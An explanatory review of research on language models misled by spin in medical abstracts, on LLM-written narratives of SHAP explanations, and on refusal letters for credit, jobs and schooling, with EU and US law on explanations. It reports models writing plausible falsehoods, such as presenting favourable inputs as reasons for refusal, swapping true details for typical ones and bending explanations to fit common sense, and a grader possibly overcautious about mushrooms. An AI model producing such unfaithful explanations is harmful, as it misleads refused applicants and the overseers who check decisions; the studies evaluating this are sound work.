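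One abstract was about a new way to find precancerous changes in the cervix. The spun version reported detection rates of 14.4% and 11.4% among women with mildly abnormal test results, and called the increase "clinically meaningful". The other version gave the rates for everyone in the trial, 21.8% and 19.9%, and said the difference was not significant. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the benefit at 7 for the spun version and 3 for the other. The model may have been responding to the choice of figures as well as the favourable wording.

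When asked directly about spin, the models identified it with an average accuracy of 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%, but it still rated treatments 2.5 points higher when the abstract contained spin.

Yun and colleagues also asked the models to summarize each abstract for a ten-year-old. A small Gemini model given the spun abstract of a trial in children with leukaemia wrote that survival was about the same in both groups, but also that treatment A "was a good thing for survival" and that girls did better than boys. Given the version without spin, it wrote that the treatment was no better than the regular medicine.

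Three of the models then rated the benefit from the summaries alone. They scored summaries of spun abstracts 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points higher than summaries of abstracts without spin, nearly the same differences as for the original abstracts. Simplification had therefore removed very little of the spin, although no human readers rated the summaries.

Language models can also introduce exaggeration that wasn't in the original paper. In an article for Stuff (2025), researchers describe nearly 5,000 summaries that ten language models wrote of medical papers and abstracts. Some models overgeneralized in as many as 73% of their summaries, for instance by changing "the treatment was effective in this study" to "the treatment is effective".

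### Warning the models

Telling each model whether the abstract contained spin reduced the average difference in benefit ratings from 3.38 to 1.94 points. When the models relied on their own earlier judgements about spin, the difference was 2.59. Asking a model to look for spin and rate the benefit in the same response reduced the difference most, to 1.14. With this method, GPT-4o Mini's rating of the spun cervical abstract fell from 7 to 4, and its rating of the other version fell from 3 to 2. These prompts also told the models to be more sceptical of abstracts with spin, so the difference may have shrunk more because the models followed that instruction than because they read the evidence better.

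The improvement was less reliable on a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin. The average difference between the versions with and without spin was 1.99 points before any warning. It fell to 1.05 with correct labels but was 2.00 with the models' own labels. Asking for both judgements together helped less than it had with the cancer abstracts.

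Newer models are very good at identifying a trial's main result. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 250 abstracts of cancer trials and asked whether each trial had met its primary outcome. The models were right 96% to 97% of the time. When the researchers edited the abstracts to reverse the result, the models' answers matched the new text in 96% to 99% of cases. But the researchers changed both the results and the conclusions of every abstract, so they did not test how the models respond when a conclusion is more favorable than the results. They also did not ask the models to rate how beneficial the treatment was, which is where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had gone wrong.

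### Registration, guidelines and checks

Investigators can publicly register a trial's primary outcome before the trial begins, so that anyone can check whether the published report has replaced it with a more favorable one. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin*, a study of acupuncture trials, compared 78 reports with non-significant primary outcomes. Spin appeared in the abstract's conclusions in 48% of trials registered in advance, 56% of those registered late and 65% of those never registered. This pattern is consistent with registration reducing spin, but each group had only 25 to 27 trials, and a rough 95% interval for the difference between trials registered in advance and those never registered runs from −9 to 44 percentage points. Investigators who register early may also be more careful in other ways.

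Registration does not eliminate spin. Readers can use a registry entry to detect a changed outcome, but the entry does not stop an author from calling a non-significant result encouraging. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, examined 66 registered trials in allergy and immunology and found spin in 35 of the abstracts. None of the myeloma trials had switched its analysis, but the reports of 20 used optimistic language.

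Reporting guidelines address the text more directly. Under the CONSORT checklist for abstracts, authors should state the primary outcome and give its result. The experiment with primary care physicians gives this some indirect support, since overstated conclusions had little effect on readers who could see the primary result clearly. There is less evidence that asking authors to tone down their conclusions works. Ghannad, Yang and colleagues ran a randomized trial of an editorial intervention against spin in abstract conclusions and found no significant effect. A summary in a BMJ bulletin is titled *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature*, but a non-significant result alone does not show that such requests are useless.

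Software could direct editors to suspicious conclusions. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked OpenAI's o1 to classify 250 cancer trials as positive or negative, first from the conclusions alone and then from the whole abstract. Of the 104 trials that had missed their primary outcome, o1 classified 10 as positive from the conclusions but negative from the full abstract. Six of those conclusions did not mention the primary outcome, one emphasized a subgroup, and one did not distinguish the primary outcome from the secondary ones. The other two were false alarms: the conclusions correctly named the better treatment, but o1 did not identify it as the control. This method detects only spin strong enough to change the model's classification, so it would probably miss much of the milder wording that human coders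 count as spin.

Another approach compares the planned outcome with the reported one. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) tested small, freely available language models on 2,496 pairs of outcomes. In one pair, the planned outcome was pain severity and range of motion in the knee, but the report gave only pain. A majority vote of three models was correct about 90% of the time. The models could also explain their decisions, but roughly one explanation in ten contained invented content, so an editor would have to check the explanations too.

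## Language-model narratives of SHAP values

A language model can turn a table of SHAP values, which measure how much each input raised or lowered one prediction, into a few paragraphs of prose. It needs no stock phrases like ABCD's, so the same program can write about loans, football matches and strokes. But no rule makes its sentences match the table, so a fluent paragraph may name the wrong input as the most important one.

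### XAIstories

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, introduced a pipeline called XAIstories (XAI stands for explainable AI). They argued that SHAP values suit data scientists better than the people whose loans or grades are at stake. A SHAP chart gives a number for every input, often dozens in all, and readers must work out how the numbers fit together. Analysts in banking and fraud detection were already writing explanations of SHAP values by hand.

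The pipeline starts with a model's prediction, for instance that a student will fail mathematics. Software computes the SHAP values, and a program puts them into a prompt along with a description of the data, an explanation of SHAP and a note on whether the prediction was correct. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then writes up to eight sentences about the inputs with the largest SHAP values. The prompt explicitly requires a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made the prediction, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness.

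Martens and colleagues showed such stories to 66 people recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks and asked them, "Do you think this story provides a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction?" They answered yes 93.2% of the time. They saw details of each case, such as the student's health and travel time, but no SHAP values. They could not know whether the story named the right inputs, so their answers measure only how plausible the stories seemed. A second group, made up of 36 data scientists, also saw the SHAP values and answered yes 77.8% of the time. People who can check a story may be harder to convince, although the two groups also differed in expertise.

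In one of the paper's sample stories, GPT-4 wrote that a rejected loan applicant lives "in their own house", although the applicant's table lists the housing as rented. Martens and colleagues used the first response they obtained, without picking the best of several, and they describe the story as understandable, natural and sufficiently detailed. The story does have those qualities, but a reader without the table would have no reason to doubt that the applicant owns the house.

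Five of the data scientists worried that the stories rest on assumptions that may be wrong. One complained of "postulating beyond the facts". Martens and colleagues reply that people also make assumptions when they turn an explanation into a story, and leave assessing the assumptions to later research.

### Rank, sign and value

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, from the same university, began that work in 2024 with an automatic check. One language model writes a narrative from a table of the four inputs with the largest SHAP values. A second model, the extractor, receives the narrative but not the SHAP values. For each input, it records the importance rank the text implies, the sign (whether the input raised or lowered the prediction) and any value the text gives for the input itself, such as the number of months. A short program then compares these records with the table.

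Suppose that the invented applicant from the earlier loan example wants to borrow for 48 months, has 150 euros in the account and has repaid two earlier loans. A language model writes: "The biggest factor was the account balance of 150 euros, which raised the risk of default. The length of the loan, 36 months, came next and also raised it. The two repaid loans raised the risk a little further." The program would compare these entries:

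| Input | In the table | Extracted from the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Loan length | rank 1, raises risk, 48 months | rank 2, raises risk, 36 months |
| Account balance | rank 2, raises risk, 150 euros | rank 1, raises risk, 150 euros |
| Repaid loans | rank 3, lowers risk, 2 loans | rank 3, raises risk, 2 loans |

Each kind of entry gets its own score:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{extracted entries that match the table}}{\text{all extracted entries}}$$

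Sign accuracy is 2/3 because the text gives the wrong sign for the repaid loans, and value accuracy is 2/3 because it gives the wrong loan length. Rank accuracy is only 1/3 because the text's single ranking mistake, swapping two inputs, puts both in the wrong place.

The extractor may misread the text, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested it in two ways. They shuffled the SHAP values in 60 tables before a model wrote about them, and the extractor, GPT-4o, found an error in every resulting narrative. They also wrote 60 narratives by hand. The extractor flagged eight of these, of which seven contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording and one was correct. These are good results, but shuffling a table usually creates several errors at once, and the extractor had to notice only one, which is easier than finding a single subtle error.

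On unaltered tables, each of the four language models in the study gave at least 82% of ranks and 96% of signs correctly. The hand-written narratives also contained errors, scoring 94% to 97% on rank and about 97% on sign. The rank accuracy of Meta's Llama 3 fell from 82% to 64% with a short prompt that did not tell the model to emphasize rank and sign.

### Tables that defy common sense

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then gave the models tables in which they had reversed the order of the inputs and flipped every sign. One such table might imply that scoring five goals reduced a team's chance of having the man of the match. A model that followed its table would match the original signs only where it misreported the table, and the models had misreported at most about 4% of signs before. Instead, 15% to 31% of the signs matched the originals, which suggests that the models had often ignored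 the table and written what made sense.

In data about students, the most frequent correction concerned the number of classes a student had failed before. The models tended to write that past failures hurt a student's chances of passing, because it is hard to think of a reason why they would help.

Here the corrections happened to restore the truth because the researchers had falsified the tables. If the table were genuine, such corrections would hide how the predictive model works. The pneumonia model that Lipton describes treated asthma as a sign of low risk, and doctors needed to know that. A language model that made the same kind of correction might tell them that asthma had raised the predicted risk, as they would expect. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, also found plausible but false statements in narratives by five more recent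 language models, with error rates that differed between social groups.

### Explingo's Narrator and Grader

Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, took another approach to checking. Their system has a Narrator, which writes the text, and a Grader, which compares it directly with the SHAP values and awards marks. Both use GPT-4o. The Grader gives four scores:

- **Accuracy** is 1 if everything in the text agrees with the explanation and 0 otherwise. A text can leave inputs out and still count as accurate.
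- **Completeness** is 2 if the text gives every input with its value and direction, 1 if some values or directions are missing, and 0 if a whole input is missing.
- **Fluency**, from 0 to 4, measures how closely the style matches a few examples that the user has written.
- **Conciseness**, also from 0 to 4, depends only on the number of words per input.

In the experiments, Zytek and colleagues rescaled the scores so that each was worth up to 4 of 16 points. A narrative that gave a feature's effect the wrong sign could still earn 12 points if it was short, complete and stylish. Users can change the weights, or have the software show the original chart whenever a narrative scores too low.

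To test the accuracy score, Zytek and colleagues labelled 50 narratives by hand, and the Grader's results matched 48 of the labels. The Grader passed one of the 16 inaccurate narratives and rejected one of the 34 accurate ones. However, they had adjusted its prompt on the same 50 narratives until it matched at least 95% of the labels, so it could do worse on new narratives.

With a plain prompt, the Narrator scored full marks for accuracy, but its prose was long and unlike the users' examples. Adding one hand-written example raised fluency from 2.5 to 3.6 out of 4 and conciseness from 0.9 to 3.7, but the share of narratives graded accurate fell to 82%. Zytek and colleagues suggest that examples can confuse the Narrator or lead it to make things up. They also found that some of the low marks were probably due to the Grader. In a set of narratives about possible malware files, the examples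 used phrases such as "the large metadata size". The Grader had each file's size but not the sizes of other files, so it could not check whether "large" was right. In the two best-scoring set-ups, it marked every narrative in that set inaccurate.

The Grader also rejected a sentence saying that a mushroom's broad gills and lack of odour made it more likely to be poisonous, although the SHAP values indicated this. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training may have made GPT-4o more cautious about the subject. Like a narrator, a grader built on a language model can rely on prior associations about mushrooms instead of the table of SHAP values.

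### Revision by critic agents

A check is more useful if it leads to a correction. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) built a system in which several language-model agents criticize a narrative written by another, the narrator. An evaluator extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the text and lists the errors, such as a wrong value for savings. A critic can add how to correct them, such as which sentence to move or which sign to reverse, and a coherence agent can suggest changes to improve the flow. The narrator then revises the text, and the cycle repeats.

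They tested five combinations of these agents on five language models. The starting point was a set of 100 narratives, 20 from each of five datasets about students, football matches, credit, diabetes and strokes. An older DeepSeek model had written four such sets, and He and Martens chose the least accurate one to leave room for improvement. By the count of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, 30 of the 100 narratives contained an error. The table gives the number that each system still judged unfaithful after two revisions:

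| Feedback to the narrator | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of errors | 3 | 14 | 6 | 21 | 23 |
| Corrections from fixed rules | 8 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Corrections summarized by a model | 9 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Rule-based corrections and coherence advice | 25 | 24 | 24 | 41 | 35 |
| Summarized corrections and coherence advice | 28 | 21 | 25 | 47 | 28 |

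The best result came from Claude with a bare list of errors, which reduced the number of errors from 30 to 3. Rank accuracy rose from 90.5% to 99%, and sign accuracy from 95.8% to 100%. The improvement does not seem to come merely from using a stronger writer. In a separate test, Claude's own first drafts had a rank accuracy of 89.5%, which feedback from fixed rules raised to 97%.

DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama often failed to fix a narrative when given only a list of its errors. When He and Martens read the 14 narratives that DeepSeek had failed to fix, they attributed ten of the failures to unclear feedback. DeepSeek did better when the critic repeated the correct figures, even though they were already in the narrator's prompt.

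Instructions could also fail by being too precise. One narrative about a student discussed the four inputs in the right order but introduced the last with "most critically". The evaluator correctly reported a problem with rank. The critic could only respond with an instruction to reorder the sentences, which were already in order, and that instruction ruled out any other change. The narrator left the text unchanged.

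Advice on coherence did the most damage. In one case the agent recommended discussing all the favourable factors together, because switching between favourable and unfavourable ones made the text disjointed. Doing so may improve the prose, but it moves inputs out of their order of importance. Some of these "errors" may matter little, since readers need not assume that a writer always starts with the most important factor. A more serious error came from the agent's occasional suggestion to describe an input's influence as the reverse of what it was, to fit common sense.

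### Errors in the checker

Many of the remaining errors were mistakes by the evaluator. He and Martens ran one of the designs for up to ten rounds, after which the evaluator still flagged 27 narratives as unfaithful across the five models. On inspection, 23 were false alarms, usually caused by vague wording. If a text says that one input "slightly" improved a team's odds and another gave a "minor" boost, it is hard to tell which mattered more.

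A single model's estimates could also vary between readings. He and Martens had Llama and Claude, as evaluators, each read the same 100 starting narratives five times. Llama's estimates of the narratives' rank accuracy ranged from 84.7% to 87.5%, while Claude's was 90.5% every time.

As a remedy, He and Martens had all five models extract the information and took a majority vote. With the error list, this reduced Claude's unfaithful narratives from 3 to 1. With summarized corrections, however, DeepSeek's count rose from 5 to 9, because it was the best extractor of the five and the weaker models could now outvote it. In 13 of 18 cases where a wrong vote caused Claude's systems to fail, DeepSeek's own extraction had been right.

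He and Martens did not study the opposite mistake, in which the evaluator passes a false narrative. They considered it impractical to check every approved text by hand, and they cite the earlier test in which GPT-4o missed none of 60 faulty narratives. With 60 cases, the true miss rate could still be about 5%, and those narratives were generated from shuffled tables, which made them easier to catch. The omission matters more here than in a simple test because the same evaluator guides the revision and then scores the result. The narrator keeps rewriting until the evaluator reports no errors, so any error the evaluator misses will survive every round.

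The formula also doesn't penalize vagueness. He and Martens count a missing value as correct, while Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave it out of the calculation. Under either rule, the false "36 months" in the loan narrative would stop counting as an error if the narrator replaced it with "a long period". This can't have affected the results much, because value accuracy was already 99% at the start, but it would matter for a less accurate narrator.

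Revision can also make a text less like a story. In one narrative about football, Claude replaced vague adverbs with "second most impactful", "third most important" and "the fourth factor". This made the ranks easier to extract and probably easier for readers to follow, but it also made the text more like a list. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) call this kind of list a description and consider it inferior to a true narrative.

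### What drives the quality of a narrative

*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used four models to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use and had three language models explain the forecasts, with eight styles of prompt. Some prompts included SHAP values, some included attributions from LIME, an alternative method that fits a simple model around one prediction, and some included no attributions. Two language models then rated the 660 explanations from 1 to 5 for accuracy, usefulness to lay readers, usefulness to experts and general helpfulness.

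The choice of language model mattered most, accounting for 20% to 50% of the variation in each score. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and the small Llama-3-8B 3.90. Elaborate prompts brought little benefit. Combining several drafts into one scored 4.44, compared with 4.35 for a simple request, but used seven times as much text. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the average score.

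Supplying attributions hardly changed the accuracy scores, which averaged 4.53 with SHAP values, 4.57 with LIME and 4.49 with neither. The scoring guide defined accuracy as agreement with the supplied attributions, in sign and approximate size, so it is unclear what the judges measured when there were none. Lukassen and colleagues infer that language models accurately report whatever information they receive. If so, a text can score well by correctly repeating the forecast and last week's consumption, without explaining how the forecasting model reached its forecast. Household electricity use is also easy to explain from general knowledge, since most people know that heating uses more electricity in winter.

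DeepSeek-R1, the top-rated model, was also one of the two judges. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the judges' scores to reduce any bias toward a model's own writing, but averaging does not remove it. They acknowledge that the judges may have other biases and that a highly rated explanation may not lead to better decisions. The explanations also covered only three weeks of one household's consumption.

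### What a perfect score leaves open

Rank, sign and value cover only part of a narrative's content. This other version of the loan narrative would score 100% on all three measures: "The length of the loan, 48 months, raised the risk most, because people who borrow for so long are usually living beyond their means. A worryingly low balance of 150 euros raised it too. Two repaid loans offered only slight comfort, lowering the risk a little." Yet nothing in the table supports the remark about living beyond one's means, and "worryingly" and "comfort" change the tone. The text also leaves out the remaining inputs, which together raised the risk by 0.10, twice as much as the credit history lowered it.

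The narratives leave out some inputs by design. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues pass only the four inputs with the largest SHAP values to the model that writes the narrative, while XAIstories passes the whole table but asks for an account of only the most important inputs. The three scores cover only the inputs that a narrative mentions, so they don't measure what the rest contributed. Some of the lay respondents in the XAIstories survey complained that the narratives covered too few factors. Martens and colleagues replied that they meant to present only the most important information. That is reasonable when a few inputs dominate, but many small effects can add up to more than the effect of any input in the narrative.

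Invented causes are harder to deal with, because the researchers want the narratives to contain causes. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told the models to suggest why each input might have had its effect. Cedro and Martens argue that people understand events through cause and effect, and that a list of influences shows what affected a prediction but not why. They propose seven measures of how far a text has the form of a narrative, but none checks whether the causes in the text are true.

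The narrative form can even misdescribe how SHAP values are calculated. In a model narrative from Cedro and Martens, the prediction "starts by looking at" the amount of credit, then the applicant's age pulls the assessment back and being a renter softens it further. Every rank and sign matches the table, but SHAP values average over every order of the inputs, so the calculation doesn't have the starting point or sequence of events that the narrative describes.

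Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to check the causes automatically. Their extractor also records each assumption as a separate sentence, and they measured its perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the sentence a low probability. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When they edited 47 assumptions by hand to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. The check failed on the narratives from reversed tables, where the assumptions should have been stranger than usual but perplexity fell for two of the four models. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues think the models found plausible-sounding reasons even for false claims. He and Martens also tried perplexity, as a measure of coherence, and abandoned it as uninformative.

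The extracted assumptions may still be useful to a human reviewer, because a claim is easier to notice on its own line than in the middle of a fluent paragraph. A bank employee who sees "people who borrow for 48 months are usually living beyond their means" listed separately can ask for evidence or delete it.

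## Explanations for people refused credit, jobs or places

A bank, employer or school could use a language model to write to the people it turns down. If the letter gives a short work history as the reason, an applicant may wait a few years before applying again. If her work history had counted in her favour, the wait would be pointless and she would not know what to challenge. Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how often language models make such mistakes, and whether some groups receive more of them.

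### Four hundred hypothetical refusals

The researchers used four public datasets: loan applications from Germany in the 1970s, a survey of private-sector employees in Saudi Arabia, school records from Portugal, and a study of US law students who later took the bar exam. For each dataset, they trained a model to predict a bad outcome, such as a bad credit risk or a failed exam. The models did not use protected attributes, such as sex, age, race and health, which the law restricts as grounds for a decision.

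The decisions Van den Bulck and colleagues studied were hypothetical. They imagined, for instance, that an employer would deny promotion to anyone likely to resign, and that a school would send pupils at risk of failing to compulsory remedial classes. They counted a predicted risk above a chosen threshold as a refusal. They took 100 refusals from each dataset and had five language models write a letter about each one. The prompt contained the person's details, comparison figures for successful applicants, the predicted risk, the threshold and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values.

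The models wrote under three conditions. The prompt either disclosed the person's protected attributes, withheld them, or disclosed them with one swapped for a false value, for example by listing a woman as a man. Comparing the resulting letters helps to locate the cause of a difference between groups:

| Letters compared | Where a difference comes from |
|---|---|
| Women's and men's, with sex disclosed | Any source |
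| Women's and men's, with sex withheld | Other details in their applications |
| The same women's, with sex disclosed and withheld | The disclosure of sex |
| The same women's, labelled as women and as men | The label |
| Women's labelled as men, and actual men's | Other details, when a label is visible |

Suppose letters to women contain more errors than letters to men. If the gap remains when the prompt omits the applicant's sex, other details in the women's applications must be causing it. If relabelling the women as men closes the gap, the label is causing it.

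Van den Bulck and colleagues scored the letters on rank, sign and value, as in the earlier checks on narratives, using a sixth language model as the extractor. They read 100 of its extractions and found mistakes in six. They also rechecked the extractions behind every significant difference between groups, so the differences they report are unlikely to come from extraction mistakes. But errors that the extractor missed could have hidden other differences.

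### Reasons that fit the refusal

The letters usually gave an applicant's details correctly. The weaker models were much less reliable about whether those details had helped or harmed the application:

| Language model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
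| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the sign errors, the language model presented an input that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. The two smallest models, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o Mini, did this with more than half of all favourable inputs, and Claude did it with 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the German data, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, and so did a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o Mini never correctly described these two inputs or a similar one about savings, while Claude and GPT-4.1 described them correctly 80% to 94% of the time.

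Some of these errors occur because the language model follows a general assumption instead of the table. Among the Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o Mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 letters, explaining that longer experience goes with "stability and commitment". The mistake affected women more because 53% of them had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, the letters correctly stated whether the most important input counted for or against the person for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

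Results for employees aged 21 to 30 were much like those for the women, and here the comparisons show the cause clearly. GPT-4o Mini gave the correct sign for their most important input 34% of the time. When the prompt listed them as older, it did so 32% of the time, so the label made almost no difference. It was correct about twice as often for employees who really were older. GPT-4o Mini was responding to the length of the employees' experience and would have made the same error whatever their age.

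Other errors occur because the language model misstates facts to fit the decision. For 33 of the 100 Portuguese students, the three most important inputs all pointed towards passing, yet the language model had to explain why the student must attend remedial classes. This can happen when the threshold is low, and here a 10% risk of failing was enough. Imagine a student whose three main inputs lower the predicted risk from an average of 40% to 15%, while the other inputs cancel out. An accurate letter would explain that the student's record was good but that the school assigns classes to everyone above 10%. The prompt included both the predicted risk and the threshold, so a language model had the information to write this.

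Ministral 14B and Mistral Large often described the favourable inputs as risks instead. Letters to some students who had never failed a class included the words "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". Such a sentence could make a student doubt a good record, and it hides the threshold, the one fact worth disputing. Students in poorer health were more often in this position than other students (44% against 25%), so their letters contained more errors. When the prompt left out health, Ministral's accuracy was 56% for students in poorer health and 75% for the others.

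GPT-4o Mini also sometimes changed a person's details. It told Saudi employees who had received job offers from other companies that they "have had limited external offers", and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. Having few offers was the most common answer among successful employees, so the model had replaced a true value with a typical one and then criticised the employee for it. This happened in 6 of 38 letters when the prompt disclosed the protected attributes and in 20 of 38 when it withheld them. Van den Bulck and colleagues do not explain why withholding them made the error more common.

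The student cases are probably more common here than they would be in practice. Van den Bulck and colleagues set the thresholds low enough to get enough refusals for their statistics, and at 10% the imaginary school assigned remedial classes to 100 of the 130 students in the test data. A school that reserved such classes for students likely to fail would have to explain fewer decisions about students with good records. But any institution with a strict threshold will turn down some people whose main inputs were all favourable, and a model is most likely to invent a reason in the letters to those people.

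All 19 significant differences in accuracy between groups came from the three weaker models. Claude and GPT-4.1 had none, mainly because they handled the difficult inputs correctly. Claude got only 1.4% of signs wrong, so any gap in sign accuracy between two groups of similar size has to be small. It got ranks wrong more often, and with around 50 people in most groups, the study could have missed a moderate gap in rank accuracy.

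### When the prompt discloses the group

Better models did not remove the differences in what the letters covered. Claude accounted for 17 of the 34 significant findings of this kind. When the prompt disclosed race, Claude often truthfully assured rejected law school applicants that race and gender had played no part in the decision. This assurance appeared in 38% of letters to non-white applicants and 12% of letters to white applicants. When the prompt listed the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%, so the racial label caused the difference.

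These assurances took up space in letters limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the inputs outside the main three when the prompt disclosed race and 28.0% when it did not. The law data had only three such inputs, so the average loss was less than half an input per letter. A law school could avoid even this loss by adding the same sentence to every letter, outside the word limit.

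Disclosing students' health led to a more serious problem. GPT-4o Mini mentioned health in 27.9% of letters to students in poorer health and 1.8% of letters to the others. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as a factor in the outcome, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used it. A check on the three main inputs would miss this error because health had no SHAP value to compare with the letter.

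To measure tone, Van den Bulck and colleagues counted positive and negative words from a standard list:

$$S=\frac{\text{positive words}-\text{negative words}}{\text{positive words}+\text{negative words}}$$

In GPT-4.1's letters to students, roughly 72 of every 100 emotive words were positive for girls and 68 or 69 for boys, which correspond to average scores of 0.44 and 0.37. Listing the girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36, so the difference came from the label. The effect is small, and the word list, which comes from research on product reviews, is crude. For example, it counts "risk" as negative even in the phrase "bad credit risk", which is hard to avoid in a letter about a loan.

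Withholding protected attributes removed most of the differences in coverage and tone but did not remove the plausible falsehoods. In the study, differences between groups were no longer significant only when a strong model was used and the attributes were withheld. Some lenders would find this hard to adopt, since the stronger models cost more and require sending customers' details to an outside company. Small models that a bank can run on its own computers avoid the privacy problem, but they were the least accurate in the study.

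The exact rates depend on one prompt, one letter per condition and some old data. The German loans are about 50 years old and the report on the bar exam data dates from 1998, so a modern lender's model might contain different surprising patterns for a language model to misdescribe. Van den Bulck and colleagues did not show the letters to applicants, so it is unknown whether a false reason would stop people from contesting a decision.

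### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a significant decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in a case where the explanation appeared to contradict the decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The agency then sent her a score indicating very good credit, and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

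A court in Vienna had to decide what further information the agency must give her. Its expert recommended giving her enough to verify the explanation, including the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR gave her a right to check the accuracy of what the agency told her.

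The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the score the agency had sent her, the agency had to explain how it had reached the real assessment. A formula alone would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that the agency could tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, a claim that anyone with access to the model could test.

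The ruling therefore requires the text to agree with the computation. A letter that attributes a decision to "challenges in the past" when the student has no failed classes would not describe the principles the model applied. But the ruling gives recipients few ways to discover such a mismatch. The Court did not adopt the expert's list, and its remarks on verifying accuracy concern the personal data behind a decision, which people can already request. A company that claims trade secrets must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A judge with the formula could compare it with the explanation, but the ruling sets out no procedure for this.

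The Vienna court still had to settle the dispute itself, according to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The European Commission has since proposed amendments to the GDPR, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the proposals were still under negotiation when the changes to the AI Act took effect in July 2026.

### The EU AI Act

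The AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a person relies on an AI system's output. The current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, education and employment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

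Article 86 contains no explicit test of accuracy. Courts may decide that a false explanation is not meaningful, especially since the Court of Justice read similar wording in the GDPR that way. The article also does not mention differences between groups, an omission that Van den Bulck and colleagues consider serious. Someone would have to compare many letters to find out whether women receive more false reasons than men, and the article does not require anyone to do this.

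It is unclear whether people can use the right yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several parts of it, including the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, but a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply.

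The same regulation may delay the right further for existing software. Under its wording, if a high-risk system is already in use before the classification rules apply, the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For now, if a computer rejects a loan application without human involvement, the applicant has a more secure claim under the GDPR.

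### The US duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. They do not cover jobs or university places. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the rule, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness.

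That last requirement conflicts with the habit of replacing a strange reason with a sensible one. An input that helped an applicant cannot be a principal reason for the refusal, so many of GPT-4o Mini's letters about German loans would fail the test. Under Regulation B's notes on its sample forms, as copied on CustomsMobile, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" rather than tick the nearest printed option, "insufficient credit references".

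The rule requires much less detail than a narrative provides. A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence". A program could copy such labels directly from the scoring system, without a language model that might introduce errors. The applicant would learn which factors mattered but might have to guess what to change. The lender also does not have to disclose how many points each factor contributed, so the applicant cannot check the reasons against the calculation.

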